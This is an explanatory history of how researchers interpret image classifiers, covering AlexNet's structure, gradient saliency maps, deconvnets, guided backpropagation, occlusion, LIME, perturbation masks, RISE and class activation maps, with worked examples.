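# How researchers learned to look inside image classifiers: from gradient maps to feature visualisation

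## What does it mean to explain an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list, such as "leopard" or "tennis ball". Since 2012 the best ones have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of constants set by an automatic procedure. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every constant in it, but reading them doesn't show why the network labels one photograph of a leopard correctly and another incorrectly. Explaining a classifier means saying why it does this in terms a person can follow and check.

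Explanations are hard to check because they can look convincing and still misdescribe what the network computes. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* only if it matches that computation. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, lists the subjectivity of explanatory pictures as a major limitation, since the inventors of a method typically judge its output by eye.

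Convolutional networks were the standard image classifiers until about 2020, when vision transformers began to compete with them. Most of this history concerns convolutional networks.

### One photograph, layer by layer

AlexNet is a good example of an image classifier. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built it for the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), gives all the network's dimensions.

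Suppose the photograph shows a leopard. The program shrinks and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network starts from 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of 363 weights, covering 11 by 11 pixels in 3 colours. The network lays the block over one corner of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it, and adds up the products. A large sum means that this patch of the picture resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter across the picture four pixels at a time, repeating the calculation at each position in a 55 by 55 grid. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel, so 96 filters give 96 channels.

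The network then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this between the layers, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood of 3 by 3 positions, which shrinks the grid from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27 and makes the result less sensitive to a pattern's exact position in the picture.

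The second layer does the same with 256 filters, but these slide over the first layer's channels instead of over pixels, so they can respond to combinations of first-layer patterns. Three more convolutional layers follow, with 384, 384 and 256 filters, on a grid that has shrunk to 13 by 13. In the last three layers, each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, with no sliding. The final layer outputs 1,000 class scores, one for each label. The softmax function turns these scores S into probabilities that add up to one: P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where the sum runs over all labels k. On a leopard photograph from the test set, every other label that AlexNet ranked as plausible was a kind of cat.

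### Where the weights come from

AlexNet's 60 million weights start out as small random numbers. The training program runs a batch of 128 labelled photographs through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gave the correct labels low probabilities. An algorithm called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers to find how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch. Krizhevsky and colleagues went through 1.2 million photographs roughly 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards.

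The labels fix the meaning of only the last layer, where each output stands for a category chosen in advance, such as "leopard". The 1,376 channels in the five convolutional layers and the 8,192 units in the two layers after them have no assigned meanings, and training leaves them responding to whatever lowered the loss. Krizhevsky and colleagues split their network across two graphics cards because one card had too little memory. In every training run, the first-layer filters on one card became largely insensitive to colour while those on the other became specific to it, although the researchers had not programmed this difference.

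They could notice this because first-layer filters are easy to inspect. Each one is a small patch of pixels that can be displayed as an image, and most show stripes at some angle or blobs of colour. A second-layer filter is a 5 by 5 by 48 block of numbers whose 48 channels don't correspond to colours, so it can't be displayed in the same way. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) remarked in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that attempts to visualise features had mostly stopped at the first layer for this reason.

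### Units, activations and gradients

A toy network is enough to define the terms. Its input is a single row of four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white): 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2. The network has one filter, two pixels wide, with weights +1 and −1. At each position, the filter subtracts the right pixel from the left one, which gives 0.1, 0.7 and −0.1. The ReLU replaces the negative value with 0, leaving 0.1, 0.7 and 0. Pooling keeps the largest value, 0.7, and the network multiplies it by 2 to get its only class score, 1.4.

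An *activation* is the number that a unit outputs for a given picture. *Unit* can mean either a neuron, which is the filter at one position (the middle one here has an activation of 0.7), or a channel, which is the same filter at every position (with activations of 0.1, 0.7 and 0 here). *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents each layer of a real network as a cube of activations, with two dimensions for the position in the image and the third for the channel. A neuron is one cell of the cube, and a channel is a slice through it.

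The *gradient* is how much an output changes for a tiny change in each input value. In the toy network, raising each pixel in turn by 0.01 and rerunning the sum is enough to find it.

| Pixel | Value | Score after raising this pixel by 0.01 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.42 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.38 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 0 |

A gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes in one picture, and it can be badly wrong about larger ones. In this example, the gradient implies that darkening the second pixel should lower the score, and for small steps it does. But darkening the pixel all the way to 0 raises the score to 1.8, because the drop in brightness between the first and second pixels becomes the largest in the picture and pooling selects it.

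Researchers don't change pixels one at a time in a real network, since this would take 150,528 extra runs for AlexNet. The Stanford course notes *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from pixels to class scores, so back-propagation can compute the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* distinguishes this from training, which takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. To explain a finished network, researchers keep the weights fixed and take the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels.

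### Why 2012 made the question urgent

*A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) traces the idea that people might not understand learning machines back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". For decades, anyone who disliked this could choose a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, which applies a sequence of simple tests to the input.

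Most computer vision researchers similarly believed that a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues give an example in a prologue they added when *Communications of the ACM* reprinted their paper. The leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

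Then AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of test photographs whose correct label is missing from the program's five best guesses. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs. A single AlexNet got 18.2%, which would still have won easily. AlexNet's creators say the field switched to deep networks within a year or two.

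The referees' complaint still held, and it now applied to the best method anyone had. The following year, Zeiler and Fergus called the lack of insight "deeply unsatisfactory" as science, and added that without knowing why a network works, people can improve it only by trial and error. Bau describes 2012 as an earthquake for the study of interpretable models. Choosing an interpretable model now meant giving up a great deal of accuracy, so people had to find explanations afterwards, by examining networks that nobody had designed to be interpretable.

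### Attribution and feature visualisation

Most of that examination has pursued one of two questions.

*Attribution* means finding which part of a particular picture decided the classifier's answer. The result is usually a heatmap laid over the picture, called an attribution map or a saliency map. In the toy network, the gradient sizes (0, 2, 2, 0) already form such a map, marking the two middle pixels.

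*Feature visualisation* aims to show what a unit responds to in general. The usual method is activation maximisation, which changes an image step by step to raise the unit's activation. In the toy network, the gradient shows that brightening the second pixel and darkening the third raises the middle neuron's activation. Continuing until the pixels reach 1 and 0 raises it from 0.7 to 1. The image now has a sharp step from white to black in the middle, and a person looking at it would correctly guess that the filter detects edges of that kind.

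Attribution and feature visualisation can use the same gradient. Attribution computes it once and leaves the photograph unchanged, while feature visualisation follows it repeatedly to produce a synthetic image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did both in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, synthesising an image to represent a whole class and computing a saliency map for individual photographs.

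Knowing what a channel responds to does not settle what a classification depends on, or vice versa. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how each position affected the classification and the most active channel in the fifth layer. That channel responded to the lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. Heatmaps show which parts of a picture mattered, but, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out, they combine all the channels at each position, so a reader can't tell which of the patterns detected there made the difference.

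The names for these methods took years to settle, and older papers can mislead a reader who expects the current usage. Zeiler and Fergus used the heading "Feature Visualization" for pictures that trace a channel's activation back to the pixels of particular photographs, which would now be called attribution. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that did most to fix the present terms, notes that attribution had also been called "feature visualization". A year later, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* still sorted the methods under its own labels, "dataset-centric" and "network-centric". As late as 2021, The Gradient called the plain saliency map "vanilla gradient ascent", although gradient ascent is the step-by-step procedure used in activation maximisation, not in saliency maps.

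### The network most people studied, and the main dates

Much of the later work is on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network from Google with a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) report in *Going deeper with convolutions* that a group of seven such networks won the 2014 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses InceptionV1 because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", so findings about it may not apply to other networks.

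The main steps, by year:

- **2009:** activation maximisation (Erhan and colleagues)
- **2010:** gradient explanations of single decisions (Baehrens and colleagues)
- **2013:** deconvolutional networks as a probe (Zeiler and Fergus); saliency maps (Simonyan and colleagues)
- **2014–2015:** guided backpropagation; DeepDream
- **2016:** Grad-CAM
- **2017:** Integrated Gradients; SmoothGrad; *Network Dissection*; *Feature Visualization*
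- **2018:** *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*; sanity checks for saliency maps
- **2020–2021:** *Zoom In*; *Multimodal Neurons*
- **2023:** Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*
- **2026:** Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*; Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*

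## Where did the first gradient methods come from?

Researchers were already looking inside trained neural networks in the 1980s. A network then might have fewer than 200 units, and a diagram of all its weights could fit on one page, so researchers could try to work out what each unit did from its weights. One early attempt showed how easy it is to misinterpret the weights.

In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (1987), Terrence Sejnowski and Sidney Lehky of Johns Hopkins University describe a network that estimates a surface's curvature from its shading. It had 122 input units, 24 output units and, between them, 27 *hidden units* whose roles nobody had specified. They trained it on 2,000 artificial images of smoothly curved surfaces until its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. Then they drew each hidden unit as a pattern of squares, white for positive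 weights, black for negative ones, and larger for larger weights.

Most hidden units looked like detectors of edges or bars at a particular angle, judging by the weights coming in from the image. They resembled cells that the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats, which neuroscientists generally took to be detectors of object boundaries. But the training images contained no sharp boundaries. The weights going out to the output units showed more clearly what the hidden units did. Some units carried information about the direction in which the surface curved most, and others about whether it bulged outwards or inwards. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) concluded in *Network model of shape-from-shading* that it is hard to deduce a unit's function solely from the patterns that excite it. One also has to know which later units it feeds, which they called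 its "projective field".

In 1989 David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau published *What's hidden in the hidden units?* in the computer magazine *BYTE*. Weight diagrams did not answer that question in general. Shultz and Elman complained that the diagrams were often most notable for their complexity and for how much they varied between networks that had learned the same problem. Sejnowski and Lehky had also suspected that some of their hidden units worked in combinations, which nobody could spot by examining one unit at a time.

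### Maps of what a network relies on

Another approach was to set aside the hidden units and find out which inputs the network needed. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) did this for networks that took PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity, as input. They had 64 scans for each of two tasks, eight from each of eight people. One network estimated how often a person was moving their eyes, and the other predicted whether a person was resting or doing a finger exercise.

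Mørch and colleagues defined the saliency of a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as the change in the network's training error when they removed that voxel from every scan. Measuring this exactly would have meant retraining the network for each of the 34,863 usable voxels. They instead estimated the change from derivatives of the error, a shortcut they took from a method for deciding which weights can be removed from a network. For the eye-movement network, they also calculated the effect of each removal directly, still without retraining, and got almost the same map. The most salient voxels were in the visual cortex for the eye-movement task and in the primary sensory-motor cortex for the finger exercise, as a neurologist would expect.

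Mørch and colleagues used the term "saliency map" for a different quantity from today's. They computed one map per network, which summarised the network's behaviour over all the training scans, so it could not be used to explain the answer for any particular scan.

Rowley et al. (1998), in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, made an early map of which parts of a photograph a neural network relied on. They divided 20 by 20 pixel images into 100 small blocks, replaced one block at a time with random noise throughout a test set, and measured how much the network's error grew. Their face detectors relied most on the eyes, then the nose, then the mouth.

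### Explaining one decision

A map for the whole network can be misleading about a single case. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether a point lies inside a right-angled triangle. Over the whole data set, the horizontal and vertical coordinates matter equally. Near the triangle's vertical side, though, the answer depends almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, because a small step sideways changes it and a small step up or down doesn't. They wrote that decision trees were the only method at the time that could explain individual decisions.

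Their proposal, which a journal published in 2010, was to use the gradient. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the positive class for an input x, the explanation of its decision about a particular input x₀ is

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀.

This *explanation vector* has one entry for each input value. The sign of an entry shows whether slightly increasing that value would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much.

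Some classifiers output only a label, which has no gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues built a second, smooth classifier that imitated the first one's labels, and used the imitation's gradient as the explanation vector. They tried this on a classifier that told handwritten 2s from 8s. The imitation disagreed with the original on 2% of the test digits. For a typical 2, the explanation vector showed which strokes to add to turn it into an 8. One training example labelled 2 was actually a dash included by mistake, and its explanation vector showed what to add and what to erase.

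The researchers ran a stricter test in chemistry, where they could compare the explanations with established knowledge. Their classifier used counts of 142 kinds of molecular fragment to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. They trained it on 2,000 compounds, computed an explanation vector for each of 4,512 others, and ranked the fragments by their average gradient. Nine of the ten fragments in the data that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, and the tenth was so rare that the classifier had seen hardly any examples. Five fragments known to counteract this effect ranked near the bottom, with an average rank of 138 out of 142.

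The local explanations also revealed an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden. Fragments called epoxides make most compounds more likely to cause mutations, but they don't have this effect in steroids, as chemists had reported in 1983. In the explanation vectors, epoxides had gradients just below zero for almost all the steroids that contained them, and positive gradients for almost all the other compounds that did.

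None of these classifiers was a neural network, but the method needs only a function with a gradient, and back-propagation computes a neural network's gradient efficiently.

### The saliency map of 2013

Simonyan and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, brought the idea to ImageNet classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar earlier technique. Their argument starts from a classifier simple enough to read. Suppose the score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values in an image I, plus a constant:

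S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c.

Here the size of each weight tells how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular photograph I₀ a linear function can approximate it, just as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a curve:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

So the gradient plays the part of the weights, but only for images very close to I₀. A different photograph has a different w.

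A colour photograph has three gradient values at each pixel, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of the three, so the saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is

M_ij = max over colours k of |w_ijk|.

A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 therefore gets a saliency of 0.5. Dropping the sign makes the map easy to display, but unlike the digit explanations, the map doesn't show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score. The researchers made each final map by averaging ten maps computed from cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

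They took the gradient of the class score, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had used the probability. The choice makes a difference when the classifier is confident. The gradient of a softmax probability is

∂P_c/∂I = P_c (∂S_c/∂I − Σ P_k ∂S_k/∂I), summed over all classes k.

The gradient of a class's softmax probability P_c with respect to the image I is P_c times the difference between the gradient of the class's score, ∂S_c/∂I, and the probability-weighted sum of all the classes' score gradients. As P_c approaches 1, that sum approaches ∂S_c/∂I and the difference shrinks to zero. A map made from probabilities would therefore fade on the photographs that the network classified most confidently, whereas the score's gradient doesn't have to vanish there.

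To test whether the maps could locate objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. They had trained their network only on image labels, without any boxes. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as examples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then used colour to extend these two regions over the rest of the picture, and the box was drawn around the largest connected piece of the object region. The segmentation was necessary because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

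With five guesses per image, this method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on boxes, had an error rate of 29.9%. Simonyan's group had entered a conventional system in the previous year's contest, on the same data, and its error rate was 50.0% even though it was also trained on boxes. This is good evidence that the gradient tends to be large on the object. But the segmentation program also helped locate the object, and entries were scored on finding the object whether or not the network relied on it. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly.

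### Running the network backwards

A few weeks earlier, Zeiler and Fergus of New York University had arrived at nearly the same calculation in a different way. Zeiler and others had proposed the *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet, in 2011 as a way to learn from unlabelled images. In 2013 he and Fergus used it only to probe an already trained classifier. The deconvnet traces one activation inside the classifier back to the pixels that produced it.

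The deconvnet starts from a photograph that has been run through the classifier. It keeps one chosen activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and then undoes the layers one at a time. It can't restore the values that pooling discarded, but it records where each maximum was (a "switch") and puts the maximum back there. Next it applies a ReLU, because the activations it is reconstructing were never negative. Finally it applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the positions that had fed into it. Repeating these steps back to the input gives an image that looks like a small piece of the photograph, with the parts that mattered most to the activation exaggerated.

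For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus displayed reconstructions of the nine strongest activations in a set of photographs, next to the patches that had caused them. Second-layer channels responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, third-layer ones to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer ones to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some fifth-layer channels responded to whole objects in varying poses. Sometimes the reconstructions clarified what a channel responded to when the patches alone did not. The patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed only the grass in the background. As a check, they used the grey-square test and found that a channel's activation fell sharply when the square hid the region that appeared in its reconstruction.

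Zeiler and Fergus then used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and some were "dead". The second-layer reconstructions contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a program samples an image too sparsely. They attributed the aliasing to the large four-pixel step between filter positions. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the aliasing disappeared from the new pictures.

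The accuracy improved as well:

| Network (single model, validation photographs) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their modified network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

Averaging six networks, one with wider middle layers, reduced the top-5 test error to 14.8%, compared with 15.3% for the seven networks that had won in 2012. The design became known as ZfNet, according to *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019).

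This is an unusually practical result for an explanation method, although the table doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. The modified network also had extra connections in its third to fifth layers, because it no longer had to fit on two graphics cards. Halving the step also applies each first-layer filter at about four times as many positions, which takes more computation. The deconvnet was needed for only half of the diagnosis, since anyone can display first-layer filters directly.

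### Three rules for the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues noticed how close the deconvnet was to their own method, which used back-propagation. Both methods apply the flipped filters when going backwards through a convolution, and both send the signal to the position of the maximum when going backwards through pooling. They differ only at the ReLU. Back-propagation blocks the signal wherever the unit's input was negative on the forward pass, because the unit was off and a tiny change would not have turned it on. The deconvnet blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative, whether or not the unit was on.

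A third rule came from the University of Freiburg the following year. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a classifier with no max-pooling layers. Its top-1 error was within half a percentage point of AlexNet's, and it had about a sixth as many weights. Without pooling there are no switches, and the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures for the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues explained that the images that excite a high-level unit are too varied for a single picture to represent, so the method needs information from a particular photograph, which the deconvnet gets from the switches. Their solution, *guided backpropagation*, gets it from the pattern of active ReLUs instead, and blocks the signal wherever the forward input or the backward signal is negative.

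The table below shows an example layer with three units. The forward input is the number that enters each unit's ReLU during the forward pass. The backward signal is the number that reaches the unit from the layer above during the backward pass. For the plain gradient, this signal measures how much the class score would change with the unit's output.

| Unit | Forward input | Backward signal | Plain gradient passes | Deconvnet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
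|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Unit A was off, so it played no part in this classification, but the deconvnet still passes its signal. Only the plain gradient keeps the evidence from unit B, which was on and counted against the class. Only unit C, which was on and counted in favour, passes under all three rules.

Suppose that one pixel feeds all three units with a weight of 1. Its value in the map is the sum of what the units pass down, which is 0 − 4 + 5 = 1 for the plain gradient, 3 + 0 + 5 = 8 for the deconvnet, and 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 for guided backpropagation. Only the plain gradient gives the score's true sensitivity to this pixel, which is 1 because the effects through units B and C nearly cancel. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither the deconvnet nor their own method computes a true gradient.

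This selectivity is also why guided backpropagation gives the cleanest pictures. In a plain gradient, each pixel's value is the sum of positive and negative effects along many paths through the network. Neighbouring pixels can have very different totals, which makes the map look grainy. Guided backpropagation removes the negative terms at every layer. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. Far more pixels are therefore exactly zero, which leaves sharp shapes on an empty background.

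Springenberg and colleagues judged the improvement by eye, on a handful of photographs. To give the deconvnet a fair chance, they added pooling to their finished network to provide switches, and they also compared the methods on a network that had used pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave the cleaner pictures both times. They did not test whether the pictures were faithful to the network, and later researchers found that guided backpropagation's pictures barely depend on the network's learned weights.

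### What a gradient leaves out

Even a correct gradient measures *sensitivity*, or how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. People who ask why a network classified a picture as a leopard usually want to know a pixel's *contribution*, or how much of the score it accounts for.

The toy network from the previous section shows the difference. The second pixel adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the score and the third subtracts 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, giving 1.4. (This calculation holds only while pooling selects the same pair of pixels.) Yet their gradients are +2 and −2, so the saliency map marks them as equally important. If the third pixel were completely black, it would contribute nothing to the score, but its saliency would still be 2.

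Pixel-by-pixel maps can also suggest more precision than they have. In his course notes, *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) points out that crisp or speckled maps often have dark pixels between bright ones. It is implausible that the dark pixels don't matter, since they probably belong to the same shape the network detected.

In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues had already described a case where the gradient fails to explain a decision. They imagined three clusters of points in a horizontal row, with the middle cluster belonging to one class and the outer two to another, so only horizontal position matters for the classification. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of the correct class is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. It therefore doesn't show that the decision depends on horizontal position, even though the classifier is more certain there than anywhere else.

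Baehrens and colleagues suggested looking at the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope itself changes. These show that the horizontal direction matters, since moving either left or right would lower the probability. But if the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are zero too. For such cases they recommended taking the gradient of a smoother imitation of the classifier. The resulting explanation describes the imitation, which differs from the original classifier in the very region that needed explaining.

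## Why did so many kinds of heatmap follow?

Researchers published about a dozen attribution methods between 2013 and 2018, most of them to fix a particular fault in the gradient map. One fault was noise, as the map could vary erratically between neighbouring pixels and between almost identical photographs. Another was *saturation*, a version of the flat-region problem that Baehrens and colleagues had described. Once a network has plenty of evidence for a class, the gradient can be close to zero for the features that decided the classification. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) gives these two faults as the reason for SmoothGrad, one of the later methods.

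Gradient pictures were also poor at separating classes. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, a map for "cat" should mark the cat. But Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues showed in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out that the gradient can fail even when it is free of noise. If a classifier is a weighted sum of pixels, its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every photograph, so a leopard and an empty wall would produce identical maps. Deep networks reduce this problem but don't remove it, and Fong and Vedaldi thought it could explain why gradient maps often highlight irrelevant parts of the picture.

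### Covering parts of the picture

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an image, so one remedy is to make large changes. Zeiler and Fergus had already done this in 2013 with their grey square, a method now called *occlusion*. In one of their photographs, hiding a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top label became "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible. Saturation matters less with occlusion, because hiding a whole face can remove enough evidence to lower the score. Bau recalls that before these maps it was far from clear that a dog classifier would depend on such a small part of the picture.

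Occlusion is slow because the network must run again for every position of the square. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, later ran it with a 64-pixel square that moved eight pixels at a time. On a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs.

An occlusion map can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Hiding one dog at a time leaves the probability at 0.9, so the map marks neither. A method has to hide regions in combination to detect the dogs' effect.

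LIME does this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it at the University of Washington to work on any classifier, including ones that have no gradient. For photographs, it first divides the picture into *superpixels*, which are patches of similar adjoining pixels. It greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

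g(z′) = w · z′, with w chosen to minimise Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each grey one, z is the altered picture, and f(z) is the probability the classifier outputs for that picture. The factor π(z) makes pictures close to the original count for more. The weights w are the explanation, and LIME keeps only a few of them (ten, in the paper's photographic example) so that a person can understand them.

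In the two-dog example, counting all four combinations equally and allowing a constant term, LIME's best fit is 0.3 + 0.4 for the left dog + 0.4 for the right dog. This gives both dogs credit, but it predicts 1.1 for the original photograph, where the classifier's actual probability is 0.9, because a weighted sum can't represent "either dog is enough". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even near the photograph, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. Superpixels are limiting too. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", hiding patches won't explain why.

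To test whether LIME helps people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier at first, and three still did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Almost half of the participants had spotted the fault without LIME, so the study is weak evidence about whether LIME helps people find subtler ones.

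Fong and Vedaldi, at Oxford, replaced random hiding with a search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the classification. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 blurs it fully. In its simplest form, the search minimises

λ Σ (1 − m) + f_c(picture blurred according to m),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The first term penalises blurring too much of the picture, the second is the probability that remains for class c, and λ sets the balance between them. They called this the deletion game. In the reverse, a preservation game, the search looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the probability high. The two games can have different answers. With the two dogs, deletion has to blur both, whereas preservation needs to keep only one.

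Fong and Vedaldi's first masks were often useless because the search found some patterns that rarely occur in photographs and that networks respond to strangely. In one case, the mask added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky instead of removing a pole from the picture. They made the masks coarser and smoother, shifted them slightly at random during the search, and preferred blurring to flat colour or noise, which create hard edges more easily. The improved masks could be quite specific, showing for example that the essential part of a Pekinese was its face.

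Each mask took 300 steps, and each step needed a gradient as well as a run of the network. The title calls the classifiers "black boxes", but the method therefore needs access to their insides. Petsiuk and colleagues, at Boston University, went back to random hiding so that they would need only the output. Their method, RISE, starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount, and multiplies it with the picture, which dims the switched-off areas to black. The importance of pixel λ in picture I is

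S(λ) = 1 / (N · E[M]) × Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) M_i(λ),

where M_i is the i-th of N masks, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, apart from the soft edges this is just the average prediction over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

In the two-dog photograph, a pixel on either dog gets 0.9. A background pixel that has no effect gets 0.7, the average over all four combinations, so only the differences between pixels in a RISE map are meaningful. When a real network found a cow in a photograph of sheep, its RISE map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training photographs had contained few black sheep.

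All these methods are expensive compared with a gradient map, which takes one forward and one backward pass:

| Method | What it changes | Runs of the network per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One grey square at a time | 441, with the settings above |
| LIME | Random sets of superpixels | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Learned mask | A blur, adjusted step by step | 300, each with a backward pass |
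| RISE | Random smooth masks | 4,000 to 8,000 |

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. RISE used 8,000 runs for ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, and some of its maps were still noisy.

### Using the last convolutional layer

A group at MIT found a much cheaper way to get a map for a particular class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, started from the fact that the last convolutional layer still records where in the picture each pattern occurs. The ordinary layers after it mix all the positions together. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and instead added up each channel over all its positions, which gives one number per channel. (The usual name for this step is *global average pooling*; a sum and an average differ only by a constant factor.) The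 class score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

S_c = Σ_k w_k Σ_xy f_k(x, y),

where f_k(x, y) is the activation of channel k at position (x, y), and w_k is that channel's weight for class c. The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the score is also a sum over positions:

S_c = Σ_xy M_c(x, y), where M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y).

M_c is the *class activation map*, or CAM. It shows exactly how much each position contributed to the score, and computing it takes no extra runs. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map marked the round upper part, and the "palace" map marked the flat lower part.

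The network has to have this structure, so the researchers had to alter and retrain existing ones. This raised the top-5 classification error from 11.3% to 13.2% for InceptionV1 and from 19.5% to 26.3% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error down to 20.9%.

Zhou and colleagues tested their maps on the ImageNet localisation task, as Simonyan and colleagues had. They kept the parts of each map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece.

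| Method | Training data | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Labels and boxes | 26.7% |
| AlexNet | Labels and boxes | 34.2% |
| CAM on InceptionV1, with an improved choice of boxes | Labels only | 37.1% |
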